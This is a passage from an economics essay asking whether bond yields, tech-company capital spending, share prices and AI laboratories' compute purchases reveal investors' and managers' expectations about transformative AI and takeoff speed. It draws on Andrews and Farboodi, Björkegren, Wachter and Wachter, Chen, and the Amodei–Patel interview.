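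It is harder to explain why yields did not rise around the slower releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. Another Metaculus question is whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the faster releases and 0.5 points around the slower ones, so even the slower releases may have been mildly encouraging. But nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, before the forecast settled above 95%, so it provides little evidence about later releases.

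### What the fall could mean for growth and extinction

Andrews and Farboodi also calculate how much investors' beliefs would have to change to explain the falls. They use the prices of inflation-linked bonds to work out the interest rates that investors expect to earn between ten and 20 years from now. Around a typical release, these rates fell by 0.098 percentage points relative to their average change over the whole period. (This is a different measure from the average fall in yields of more than 0.10 points.)

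They interpret this using a version of the interest-rate rule from the previous section. In their model, greater uncertainty about growth would lower rates more at longer horizons, because uncertainty compounds. Rates fell by about the same amount at every horizon, so they conclude that uncertainty played little part. That leaves expected growth (g) and the annual chance of an extreme outcome (δ), meaning either extinction or such abundance that money has no use:

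−0.098 = σ × (change in g) + (change in δ)

Here σ, set to 2, measures aversion to both risk and uneven consumption. If only growth expectations changed, expected annual growth fell by 0.098 ÷ 2 = 0.049 percentage points. If only the chance of an extreme outcome changed, that annual chance fell by 0.098 percentage points. Both could also have fallen, for example expected annual growth by 0.03 points and the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.038 points.

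These figures are for a single release. Over 30 releases, they add up to 1.47 points less growth a year, which is most of the 1.8% that Chow and colleagues treat as normal, or a 2.93-point lower annual chance of an extreme outcome. To fall that far, the chance must have started at 2.93% a year or more, which implies at least a 59% chance over 30 years. It is hard to believe that bond investors thought this in 2022. Their estimates might have risen again between releases, but more likely the model's explanation for the fall in yields is wrong. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call its assumptions implausible.

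Bond prices also provide direct evidence that the chance of an extreme outcome cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, the price ratio described in the previous section would have stayed the same. Instead, long-term ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked bonds that pay out on the same day, which suggests that investors also came to expect less inflation.

The 2025 estimates were larger. The first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reported an average fall in yields of nearly 0.12 points and suggested that the releases had made investors more pessimistic about AI's effect on growth. The September 2025 version used 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, including some from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. It reported median changes instead of averages, did not correct its p-values for the number of bonds tested, and did not sort the releases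 by what forecasters learned. Its equivalent of the 0.098-point fall was 0.208 points. The estimate has halved as the number of releases has doubled, but the two versions also use different bonds and horizons, which could account for some of the change.

### Other explanations for falling yields

The simplest interpretation is that investors expect AI to make people poorer, or at least to raise living standards less than they had thought. Yields fell mainly when forecasters became more optimistic about AI's progress, so investors were probably not reacting to disappointment with the technology. On this interpretation, they would have to believe that AI is advancing quickly and that this is bad for consumption.

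Other explanations are consistent with investors expecting more growth. In Maresca's 2026 model, the gains from AI go to owners of risky assets rather than to buyers of safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss a model by Ricardo Caballero in which AI makes wealthy households wealthier. These households save a larger share of their money than others do, so demand for safe assets rises and interest rates fall, even if everyone expects to consume more.

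Both of these explanations depend on AI news making the owners of risky assets richer, so one might expect share prices to rise around the faster releases. Andrews and Farboodi find no clear movement in the S&P 500 index or in the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several leading laboratories use. This is weak evidence against both explanations, because share prices are volatile enough to hide a modest effect.

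There is little sign that AI news lowers yields by making US government debt safer. In theory it could, because faster growth would bring in more tax, and investors who worried less about default would accept a lower yield. But the price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the releases. If only the government had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should also have widened around the faster releases, and it did not. This second test is imperfect because good news about AI could make some companies safer too.

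Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. Whatever the explanation, if good news about AI currently lowers long-term rates, investors could become much more confident in AI without rates rising. A small response to one release may not show what would happen if most investors expected growth of 30% a year, but it does weaken Chow and colleagues' assumption that belief in AI must push rates up.

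### Open-weight and closed models

Nearly all the models in the 2025 sample were closed, meaning their developers kept the parameters secret. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) added many more open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. His sample has 24 closed and 23 open-weight models, released between November 2022 and August 2025. The open-weight models come mainly from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek and Google.

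He found that long-term yields fell around closed releases and rose around open-weight ones. These are his estimates of the change in US government bond yields, in percentage points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, relative to the general trend:

| Bond maturity | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −0.098 | −0.045 |
| 5 years | −0.198 | +0.116 |
| 10 years | −0.195 | +0.128 |
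| 30 years | −0.176 | +0.128 |

For 30-year bonds, the p-value is 0.01 for the fall, 0.06 for the rise around open-weight releases, and below 0.01 for the difference between them. These values are slightly too low, because his own checks show that the method understates the uncertainty. The rise is also less reliable than the fall, as it becomes hard to distinguish from the general trend when he uses a five-trading-day window or allows for other news. Both movements are smaller for inflation-linked bonds.

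When Björkegren combined the two kinds of release, the overall effect was close to zero. If open-weight releases push yields back up, that would help explain why the cumulative effects in the earlier work were implausibly large. He calculates that the 2025 estimates implied that two years of releases had left long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, when the average yield was about 4.25%.

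These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that yields respond simply to progress in AI, since open-weight and closed models use similar technology. Open-weight models tend to be less capable, and many come from China, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yields when he sorted the releases by performance, by distance from the best model of the time or, among the open-weight models, by country. Investors might instead care about who benefits. A closed model may bring most of its profits to one company, while an open-weight model lets many firms build their own systems. Those firms may borrow to do so, which would push interest rates up. This would fit the explanations in which yields fall because the gains go to the wealthy, but Björkegren does not claim to have shown it. He also accepts that the two kinds of release may have coincided with different news by chance.

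Like Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren sorted releases by whether Metaculus forecasts had moved earlier or later, but unlike them, he found no clear difference in yields. He grouped open-weight and closed models together, so opposite effects might have cancelled out. Among closed models alone, yields seemed to fall more when the forecast moved earlier, though his estimates are too imprecise to rely on. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek releases to their sample, yields still fell around the faster releases, but the evidence was weaker.

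### Whether any of this is about takeoff speed

Andrews and Farboodi call a release "faster" if forecasters afterwards expected general AI to arrive sooner. This label could easily mislead someone interested in takeoff speed, because it describes a change in timelines and does not show whether forecasters also came to expect less time between general AI and superintelligence.

Metaculus has a question about how many months will pass between a weak form of general AI and superintelligence. Andrews and Farboodi thought it had too few forecasts to use, as only 344 people had answered it by June 2026, compared with more than 1,900 for the question they chose. Even with better forecasts, they would have to separate news about takeoff speed from news about arrival dates, for example by comparing releases that changed the expected length of takeoff but not the expected arrival date. Sorting 30 releases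 by both speed and date would leave seven or eight in each of four groups.

Their calculation of what the falls mean for growth and extinction is no more informative about takeoff speed. It uses interest rates for the period starting ten years from now, to allow time for AI to begin affecting growth. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the whole of takeoff to happen before then. If investors switched from expecting a five-year takeoff to a one-year takeoff, both ending within the decade, they might not change their view of growth after year ten, and the calculation would then show no effect.

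## Share prices and capital spending as evidence of what firms and investors believe

Bond yields give little sign that investors expect transformative AI soon. The largest technology companies seem more confident, judging by their spending. In 2025, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $381 billion on long-lived assets, mostly data centres and the chips inside them, and planned to roughly double that in 2026.

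Some people take this as evidence of what the companies' managers believe:

1. Firms invest only where they expect to recover the cost and earn a reasonable return.
2. The new data centres cannot earn that much unless AI makes the firms that own them far more productive.
3. Firms are building them anyway.
4. So their managers expect AI to make the firms far more productive.

This is an argument from revealed preference, which means inferring what someone believes or wants from what they choose. These managers should know more about AI than most bond traders do, because Alphabet and Meta develop advanced models themselves and Microsoft supplies OpenAI with computing power.

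### How much the firms are spending

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use the spending to estimate how large a rise in productivity managers have in mind. (Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and her brother Jonathan works at the investment firm Point72.) They start with these totals for the five companies:

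| Year | Capital spending ($ billions) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | Company accounts |
| 2023 | 150 | Company accounts |
| 2024 | 226 | Company accounts |
| 2025 | 381 | Company accounts |
| 2026 | 755 | Company forecasts, except for Microsoft |
| 2027 | 1,090 | Wachter and Wachter's estimate |

Microsoft does not publish an annual forecast, so its 2026 figure comes from analysts' estimates and its recent quarterly spending. None of the five companies has published a forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from contracts, leases and revenue forecasts. Some of the contracts are to supply AI laboratories with computing power, so the estimate partly reflects the laboratories' expectations.

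In July 2026, Amazon raised its capital spending plan for the year from $200 billion to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026). Alphabet raised its plan that month from about $180 billion to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). These increases bring the 2026 total for all the companies to about $795 billion.

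Even the original forecast equals about 2.4% of US GDP, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s. The comparison is approximate because the companies spend some of the money abroad.

### From spending to a productivity boom

To estimate how much AI capital the companies had before the boom, Wachter and Wachter assume that their spending in 2022 only replaced equipment that had worn out or become obsolete. If a quarter of the equipment needed replacing each year, and the companies spent $155 billion replacing it, they had $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of equipment.

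They also assume that firms keep investing until the last dollar only just breaks even. In their model, this means that if productivity rises by a factor of X, firms want X times as much capital. Suppose productivity rose by this factor just before 2024. In the first year, firms would replace a quarter of their old capital and expand the total from $620 billion to $620 billion × X. In each of the next three years, they would replace a quarter of the larger total. Over the four years, they would spend, in billions of dollars:

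620 × (0.25 + (X − 1) + 3 × 0.25X)

The table's figures for 2024 to 2027 add up to $2,452 billion, which makes X about 2.7. If the model is right, managers are acting as if AI has made this part of the economy 2.7 times as productive.

Only a quarter of the $2,452 billion comes from company accounts, and over 40% is the estimate for 2027. But the result depends more on the assumptions than on the exact spending. Adding the July increases raises X only from 2.69 to 2.73, whereas X falls to about 2.2 if AI capital wears out at 15% a year instead of 25%. In slides for the paper, Wachter and Wachter calculate that X would be between 3.4 and 5.0 if firms did most of their catching up at the end of the period, which is closer to what the table shows.

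The AI sector makes up only about 3% of the US economy in the model, so a 2.7-fold rise in its productivity adds only about 5% to GDP by 2030. To get larger effects, Wachter and Wachter assume that another boom of the same size has a 50% chance of happening in 2029 and again in 2030:

| Further booms | Probability | GDP added by AI by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
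| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The 50% is an assumption and does not come from the investment data. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter explained that nobody knows what will happen and that a coin flip is the best way to represent that uncertainty. Weighting the three outcomes by their probabilities gives an average gain of about 26% of GDP. If the chance of a boom were 10% a year, the average would be about 8.5%, and the model would fit the spending up to 2027 exactly as well.

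So the spending itself supports only the smallest of the three outcomes, and only if firms are investing rationally. A 5% gain is still much larger than some economists expect. Wachter and Wachter compare it with Daron Acemoglu's estimate, based on which tasks AI can do, that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

A gain of 5% would also be compatible with low interest rates. Wachter and Wachter calculate that if there were no further booms by 2030, the safe interest rate after that would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points, even with a 4% annual chance of later booms. Managers and bond investors could therefore have similar expectations about AI, even though heavy spending and calm bond markets appear to conflict.

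### What the spending has to earn

The slides contain a simpler version of the argument. The companies are investing about $2.5 trillion over four years. They need a return of about 15% a year, and about 25% of the capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If all of it were in use at once, it would have to earn

$2.5 trillion × (0.15 + 0.25) = $1 trillion a year

after the companies had paid for staff, electricity and other running costs.

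The true figure is lower, because some of the equipment bought in 2024 will be gone by the end of 2027. Wachter and Wachter calculate that, if there are no further booms, the companies will have about $1.76 trillion of AI capital after 2030 and that it will earn about $680 billion a year, compared with an estimated $240 billion before the boom.

Managers can think this possible without believing in superintelligence. Even $1 trillion is only about 3% of US GDP, and the companies sell to the whole world. Managers would have to believe that AI will be one of the most profitable products ever sold, but AI could be that profitable without changing most of the economy much.

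Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Wachter and Wachter interpret as 300 million extra workers producing $52 trillion a year. The AI sector's output would have to grow about 22-fold from its 2027 level in the model to reach that. That is roughly three more booms of the same size, one more than in their most extreme scenario.

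### Other reasons to spend

In their review of forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues treat technology companies' investment as an implicit forecast of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. They take this forecast more seriously than earlier enthusiasm for AI because the companies are risking so much money. The most ambitious AI project of the 1980s, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Large technology companies now spend hundreds of times that on AI infrastructure every year.

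But the same companies make some of the boldest claims about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues warn that the claims and the spending reinforce each other, so a forecaster should not count them as two independent pieces of evidence.

Firms might also invest because they fear what a rival could do. In a hypothetical example, a company with an existing business worth $1,000 billion can spend $100 billion on data centres that will bring in only $60 billion, a loss of $40 billion. But the company thinks there is a 10% chance that powerful AI will arrive soon, and that a rival would then take half its existing business if the company had no data centres of its own. Building them avoids an expected loss of 0.10 × $500 billion = $50 billion, which is more than the $40 billion the project loses. An outsider who assumed that the data centres had to pay for themselves would conclude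 that the company was confident in AI, even though it saw only a 10% chance of powerful AI arriving soon.

Wachter and Wachter accept that a race could lead firms to build more than they can all use, so they repeat their calculation for each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity is 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Every company therefore needs a large gain to justify its spending, but the gain could come from winning customers from rivals. Oracle was a small player in 2022 and may expect a larger share of the market. If each of the five companies expects to beat the other four, they can all justify heavy spending even if none of them expects much from AI as a whole.

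The companies may also be spending because they lack better uses for their money. Sarma and colleagues note that a handful of firms control most of the capital and have few other investments that look as attractive. A company in that position might build data centres even if its hopes for AI were fairly modest. This explanation is less convincing for companies that have to raise money to build them. Meta sold about $30 billion of bonds in November 2025, and Oracle announced a $50 billion fundraising programme in February 2026.

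Executives may also have reasons of their own to invest. They may enjoy running a bigger company, or think that shareholders will forgive them for losing money alongside everyone else but not for missing the boom. If they expect the government to rescue them, they have less reason to fear failure. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that her model does not include bailouts. She also agreed that she and her brother had assumed firms invest rationally, and that their argument would be much weaker if firms were investing without thinking about the future.

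She defended the assumption by saying that the largest US companies have used their capital quite successfully over the past 20 years. Her interviewer, Teddy Downey, disagreed. He said that these companies had grown largely by buying their competitors, and that Meta's own projects, such as the metaverse, had mostly failed. Executives' incentives may also lead them to invest too little, if they are cautious and prefer a quiet life. They would then be expecting an even larger boom than their spending suggests.

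Finally, managers may sincerely expect a boom and be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers then needed. Wachter and Wachter think American railways are the closest precedent. The network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, then shrank to about 93,000 by 2020. Yet income per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910, and most of the shrinkage came after people began travelling by car. Jessica Wachter adds that the fibre-optic cables are now in use.

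These examples show that overbuilding can accompany a real transformation, but they are not very reassuring about AI chips, because chips go out of date within a few years, while cable can stay in the ground until customers want it. The slides therefore describe the 2.7-fold rise as an upper bound on the true gain, even though Wachter and Wachter think a fuller calculation of what managers believe would give a higher number.

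The spending is therefore good evidence that managers see a serious chance of AI being enormously profitable. It is much weaker evidence that they expect AI to transform the economy, because they would probably spend heavily even if they didn't.

### What goes into a share price

Share prices could show whether investors agree with managers, and sometimes investors seem to disagree. SiliconANGLE reported a fall in Alphabet's share price alongside its increased spending in July, though one fall does not show what investors think of AI.

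Some say that AI companies' high valuations show that investors expect AI to be transformative, while *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* draws the opposite conclusion from share prices. Both arguments are difficult to make because a share's price depends not only on expected profits but also on the return investors require for waiting and taking risks, and on whether the shares would pay off when investors most need the money.

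Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate how likely AI booms are after 2030. In May 2026, the price of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was about 94 times the dividends those companies paid in a year. In other words, dividends were 1.06% of the price. A standard formula says that

dividends ÷ price = required return − growth in dividends

Wachter and Wachter put the return investors require from shares at about 8% after inflation, the sum of 2.7% on 30-year inflation-linked bonds and an assumed 5% or so for the extra risk of shares. To deliver that return, dividends must grow by about 7% a year. A 4% annual chance of an AI boom that raises productivity by 169% (to 2.7 times its previous level) would produce that growth on average, since 0.04 × 169% ≈ 7%.

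This is a shaky basis for a forecast. If investors required an extra return of only 3% for the risk of holding shares, the same price would imply two percentage points less growth and a chance of under 3%. The formula leaves out the money companies spend buying back their own shares, so it overstates how fast total profits must grow. Wachter and Wachter also apply a growth rate for 500 companies to the AI sector alone.

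People who think share prices are too low for transformative AI to be near face a similar problem. If expected growth and the required return both rise by three percentage points, the formula gives the same price. This could easily happen, because AI might make shares riskier as well as more profitable. Wachter and Wachter also model an economy in which everyone shares in AI booms. Shares then pay off most when people are rich and need the money least, so investors demand a higher return. At a moderate level of risk aversion, the extra return they demand rises by 0.03 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on how much of the economy AI takes over. The value of a claim on everything people consume remains 49.5 times annual consumption in every scenario, with or without AI. This result depends on a particular assumption about people's willingness to shift consumption over time, but it shows that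 investors could come to expect a huge boom without valuations changing.

### Buying AI shares out of fear

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which AI shares are expensive because investors are afraid of AI. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper. In a preface he wrote himself, he says the paper contains some errors, including an incorrect proof about when people would choose to block AI development. The results on share prices do not depend on that proof.

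In the model, a typical household owns shares and relies on income from work. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it. The household's consumption therefore falls to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times its previous level. AI companies' dividends rise 3.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for other companies.

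AI shares therefore work like insurance. They pay out most when the household has become poorer. Chen assumes a degree of risk aversion at which losing a quarter of its consumption makes the household value an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much (0.75 to the power of −4). So it will pay a high price for AI shares even if a singularity is unlikely. These are the prices of the two kinds of share as multiples of their annual dividends:

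| Annual chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

The risk of extinction lowers the price of AI shares because insurance is useless if nobody survives to collect it.

In Chen's model, the high price of AI shares depends on the household expecting to lose out from a singularity. With no chance of a singularity, the formula values both kinds of share at about 9.5 times their dividends. That falls to about 9.1 for AI shares if there is a 1% annual chance of a singularity in which the household keeps its full share of consumption. The singularity would still more than triple AI shares' dividends, but the household would by then be 50% richer and would value the extra money less.

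Households cannot fully insure themselves, because founders and early investors own much of the equity in AI companies, and some of the companies that will matter do not exist yet. If households could buy a stake in all of them, most of the extra demand for listed AI shares would disappear.

Chen chose the model's numbers to illustrate the idea and did not estimate them from data. As supporting evidence, he notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, though he acknowledges that faster earnings growth could explain part of that. If fear were a major influence on prices, one might also expect AI shares to rise when a new model impresses forecasters, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in Nvidia's shares around such releases.

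Chen's model and Wachter and Wachter's model differ on whether AI raises or lowers the return that investors require on AI shares, because they make different assumptions about who gains from an AI boom. Investors require a higher return if they share in the boom and accept a lower one if it makes them poorer. Forecasters therefore need to know which outcome investors expect before they can infer expected profits from share prices.

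### Size and speed

Wachter and Wachter estimate the size of a productivity gain but assume its speed. They treat the first boom as a single jump that happened before 2024. For later booms, they use the annual probability of a boom to represent speed, with 50% for changes that happen within a few years and 4% for changes spread over decades. Because the 50% is an assumption, it is not evidence that takeoff will be fast.

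Capital spending cannot show how much of the boom has already happened, because firms that expect another boom soon will build some capacity in advance. In Wachter and Wachter's formula, firms whose productivity has risen 1.9-fold, with a 50% chance of another 1.9-fold rise the following year, want as much capital as firms whose productivity has risen 2.7-fold and will rise no further. The same demand for data centres can therefore reflect very different expectations about how fast productivity will grow.

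Capital spending grew by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and the forecasts in the table imply growth of 98% in 2026. Wachter and Wachter point out that standard models predict the opposite after a single jump in productivity, with spending surging and then slowing. The acceleration could mean that companies expect AI to improve quickly, but there are other possible explanations. Chips take time to manufacture and data centres need power supplies, so companies may have been unable to spend the money sooner. Managers may also have become more optimistic each year about how profitable AI will be, without changing their minds about how quickly it will improve.

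Capital spending is better evidence about timelines than about takeoff speed. If chips last about four years, a company that buys them in 2027 needs paying customers for them by 2031 at the latest, so its managers must think it reasonably likely that demand for AI will be very large by then. That demand could come from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and stays at that level for a decade, or from AI that goes on to do all of them within a year. A software-only takeoff would be especially hard to detect in spending figures, since it does not require hardware growth.

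High share prices don't distinguish a sudden takeoff from a gradual one either. Chen's singularity happens in a single year, but he adapted his model from one by the economists Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, in which new companies gradually displace existing ones and their workers. Investors in that model also accept lower returns on growth companies' shares, and so pay more for them, because the shares protect them against losses from this displacement.

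## Revenue, fundraising and compute purchases at the AI laboratories

Big technology companies rent some of their data centres to AI laboratories, whose managers see new models before almost anyone else. If those managers expected a fast takeoff soon, one might expect them to rent all the computing power they could get. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive why he wasn't doing so in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026).

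Amodei had just said that a "country of geniuses in a data center" was about as likely as not to exist within one to three years, and that he was at least 90% confident it would exist within ten. Patel replied that AI able to do everything a Nobel Prize winner can do would be worth trillions of dollars, so anyone who expected it that soon should want the largest data centre possible. Yet Amodei had been stressing that Anthropic bought computing power more responsibly than its competitors, which Patel thought would be rational for someone who expected slower progress. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company had said it would spend $50 billion on infrastructure in the United States, while Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone.

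This is the "if it were near" argument again, but here the person whose behaviour is in question gave a detailed reply.

### Amodei's reply

A laboratory must order computing power a year or two before using it, because data centres take that long to build or reserve. In early 2026, Amodei was therefore deciding how much computing power Anthropic would have in 2027. By his account, its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027. To match that, he could order $1 trillion of computing power a year, a commitment of about $5 trillion over five years.

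But he said that if revenue turned out to be $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. A fairly small error in the growth rate would leave revenue much lower than that. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, and if the tenfold growth came a year late, it would be $100 billion. In both cases Anthropic would owe $1 trillion a year.

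Amodei was fairly confident about when the technology would arrive, but much less sure how long it would then take to earn trillions of dollars. He thought it might take one year, two or even five. AI that could in theory cure every disease would earn little until people had tested the drugs, manufactured them and got regulatory approval. Ordinary companies also need time for legal and security checks, even when they are keen to buy. This is the difference between what Davidson calls capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff, and Anthropic's ability to pay its bills depends on impact takeoff.

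Amodei bought enough computing power to support revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, accepting that Anthropic would have to turn customers away if its revenue kept growing tenfold.

### Patel's rejoinders

Patel first objected that a country of geniuses would not need to wait for customers. If JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to use it, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on AI research, which would speed up further progress. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run a real country of geniuses, and suspected that Amodei meant something less impressive by the phrase.

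Patel also thought that the purchases were too small even for the slowest of Amodei's timelines. People earn about $50 trillion a year in wages, so a company that expected to automate most thinking work by 2029 should want about $10 trillion of computing power by then. Amodei replied that the industry as a whole was heading for multiple trillions. He estimated that it would build 10–15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and about three times as much each year after that, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, that would cost between $3 trillion and $4.5 trillion a year. Patel pointed out that this was the total for all companies combined, and suggested that Anthropic might have only 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028. Amodei said this was too low but would not give the real number.

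Amodei doubted that a laboratory would gain much by spending $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion, and Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

Patel eventually agreed with Amodei's purchasing decisions, but only because Patel thought the "country of geniuses" was a long way off. He thought Amodei was acting like someone who expected AI to take ten years to generate trillions of dollars. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to imagine the industry's revenue not reaching trillions before 2030.

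The point about AI research is the hardest for Amodei to answer, because slow adoption by customers doesn't explain why a laboratory wouldn't want more computing power for its own research. He said that research has diminishing returns. If a laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for research from 50% to 70%, its next model could be only 1.4 times as large and would be only slightly better. This makes sense if research continues much as it has so far. But in a software-only takeoff, each improvement would speed up the next, and the extra computing power could be worth far more. Someone who expected that to begin within two years would have a strong reason to buy as much as they could afford.

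Amodei's reasoning therefore suggests that he expected a more gradual takeoff. He said so elsewhere in the interview, describing a "soft takeoff" of smooth but steep exponentials. What he said is better evidence of his beliefs about takeoff speed than the size of his compute orders.

### Why orders can understate expectations

A laboratory's order for computing power can be much smaller than the demand it thinks possible, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. The laboratory must order two years in advance. Each dollar's worth of computing power will bring in $1.50 if customers want it and nothing if they don't. The laboratory thinks there is a 30% chance that customers will want $100 billion of computing power, a 30% chance that they will want $300 billion, and a 40% chance that they will want $1,000 billion.

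| Order ($ billions) | Average profit ($ billions) | Result if customers want only $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | Profit of $50 billion |
| 200 | 55 | Loss of $50 billion |
| 300 | 60 | Loss of $150 billion |
| 1,000 | −220 | Loss of $850 billion |

The laboratory expects customers to want, on average, $520 billion of computing power. Ordering $300 billion would earn it the most on average, because it loses a dollar on every dollar's worth that goes unused but misses out on only 50 cents of profit for every dollar's worth it lacks. If losing more than $50 billion would bankrupt it, it will probably order $200 billion instead, giving up $5 billion of average profit to avoid a 30% chance of bankruptcy. An outsider who took that order as the laboratory's forecast would think it expected less than half the demand it actually expected.

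A second laboratory might be certain that customers will never want $1,000 billion, and give a 30% chance to $100 billion and a 70% chance to $300 billion. Its average profits from ordering $100 billion, $200 billion or $300 billion are the same as the first laboratory's, so it also orders $200 billion. A forecaster who saw only the orders could not tell that the first laboratory gave a 40% chance to $1,000 billion and the second gave it none.

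Big technology companies may spend more than their forecasts justify to protect their existing businesses from rivals. A laboratory with little other income has to worry more about surviving. Alphabet might therefore spend more boldly than Anthropic even if their managers had the same expectations about AI.

### What buying too little cost Anthropic

Anthropic has bought much more computing power since February. In a November filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the company reported signing about $895.4 billion of purchase and lease contracts, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure (CNN Chile, *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, 2026). About $447.5 billion of this falls before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. The rest runs as late as 2045 (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals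 AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026).

A total this large is still consistent with the caution Amodei described. The $69.8 billion is about what Anthropic would take in over a year if its revenue stayed at the level of July to September 2026. From then until the end of 2030, the contracts average about $116 billion a year, though Anthropic can sign more. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that the total also leaves out an estimated $150–175 billion of possible payments under deals with no fixed spending commitment.

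Anthropic has since had the opposite problem. It made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, between April and June 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million in the next quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to computing power rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than it would have under a multi-year contract. CNN Chile reports that the company also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for its donation programme.

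The loss was about 3% of that quarter's revenue, and Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. These figures support Amodei's argument that buying too little compute is much less dangerous than buying too much, although the accounts do not show how many customers Anthropic had to turn away.

### When revenue growth points to transformative AI

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project see revenue as one of several useful signs of AI progress. They argue that extremely fast revenue growth over an unusually long time would point to transformative AI.

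The argument gets stronger as revenue grows. A start-up can grow from $100 million to $1 billion a year by selling something ordinary. But if Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold every year from $10 billion at the end of 2025, it would reach $10 trillion at the end of 2028, about a tenth of the world economy today. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, the company estimates that the world's knowledge workers produced about $40 trillion of economic value in 2025. At that growth rate, Anthropic's revenue would pass this figure in the second half of 2029. Well before then, either growth must slow or AI must be doing a large part of the world's knowledge work.

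Amodei doesn't expect even a "country of geniuses" to be an "infinitely compelling product". He thinks it might multiply a company's revenue by three to five a year, or perhaps ten, when the company is already earning hundreds of billions. He notes that no company that large has ever grown so fast.

At that scale, the growth rate would also be some evidence of the speed of impact takeoff. Revenue that triples every year takes just over four years to go from $100 billion to $10 trillion, while revenue that grows tenfold every year takes two. The growth rate would be weaker evidence of progress in capabilities, because even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, laboratories' revenue might keep growing quickly for years as more companies learned to use existing systems.

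### Comparing the February figures with the latest ones

The figures Amodei gave in February were run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic booked nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, about half of the $9–10 billion that Amodei mentioned. Neither figure is wrong, because when revenue is growing this fast, the last month of a year brings in far more than the average month.

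| Date | Revenue at an annual rate ($ billions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 4 | Press report that gives no source |
| End of 2025 | About 9 | Company statement |
| Early April 2026 | Over 30 | Company statement |
| Early May 2026 | Over 47 | Company statement |
| End of July 2026 | Over 50 | Press report of what Anthropic told investors to expect |
| July to September 2026 | 68 | Four times the quarterly revenue in the company's filing |

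The May figure comes from Anthropic's (2026) announcement of a funding round. A commenter quotes the two earlier company statements in meetpateltech's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding at $965B post-money valuation* (2026), an online discussion of the round. Both press reports are from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026), which does not name a source for either figure.

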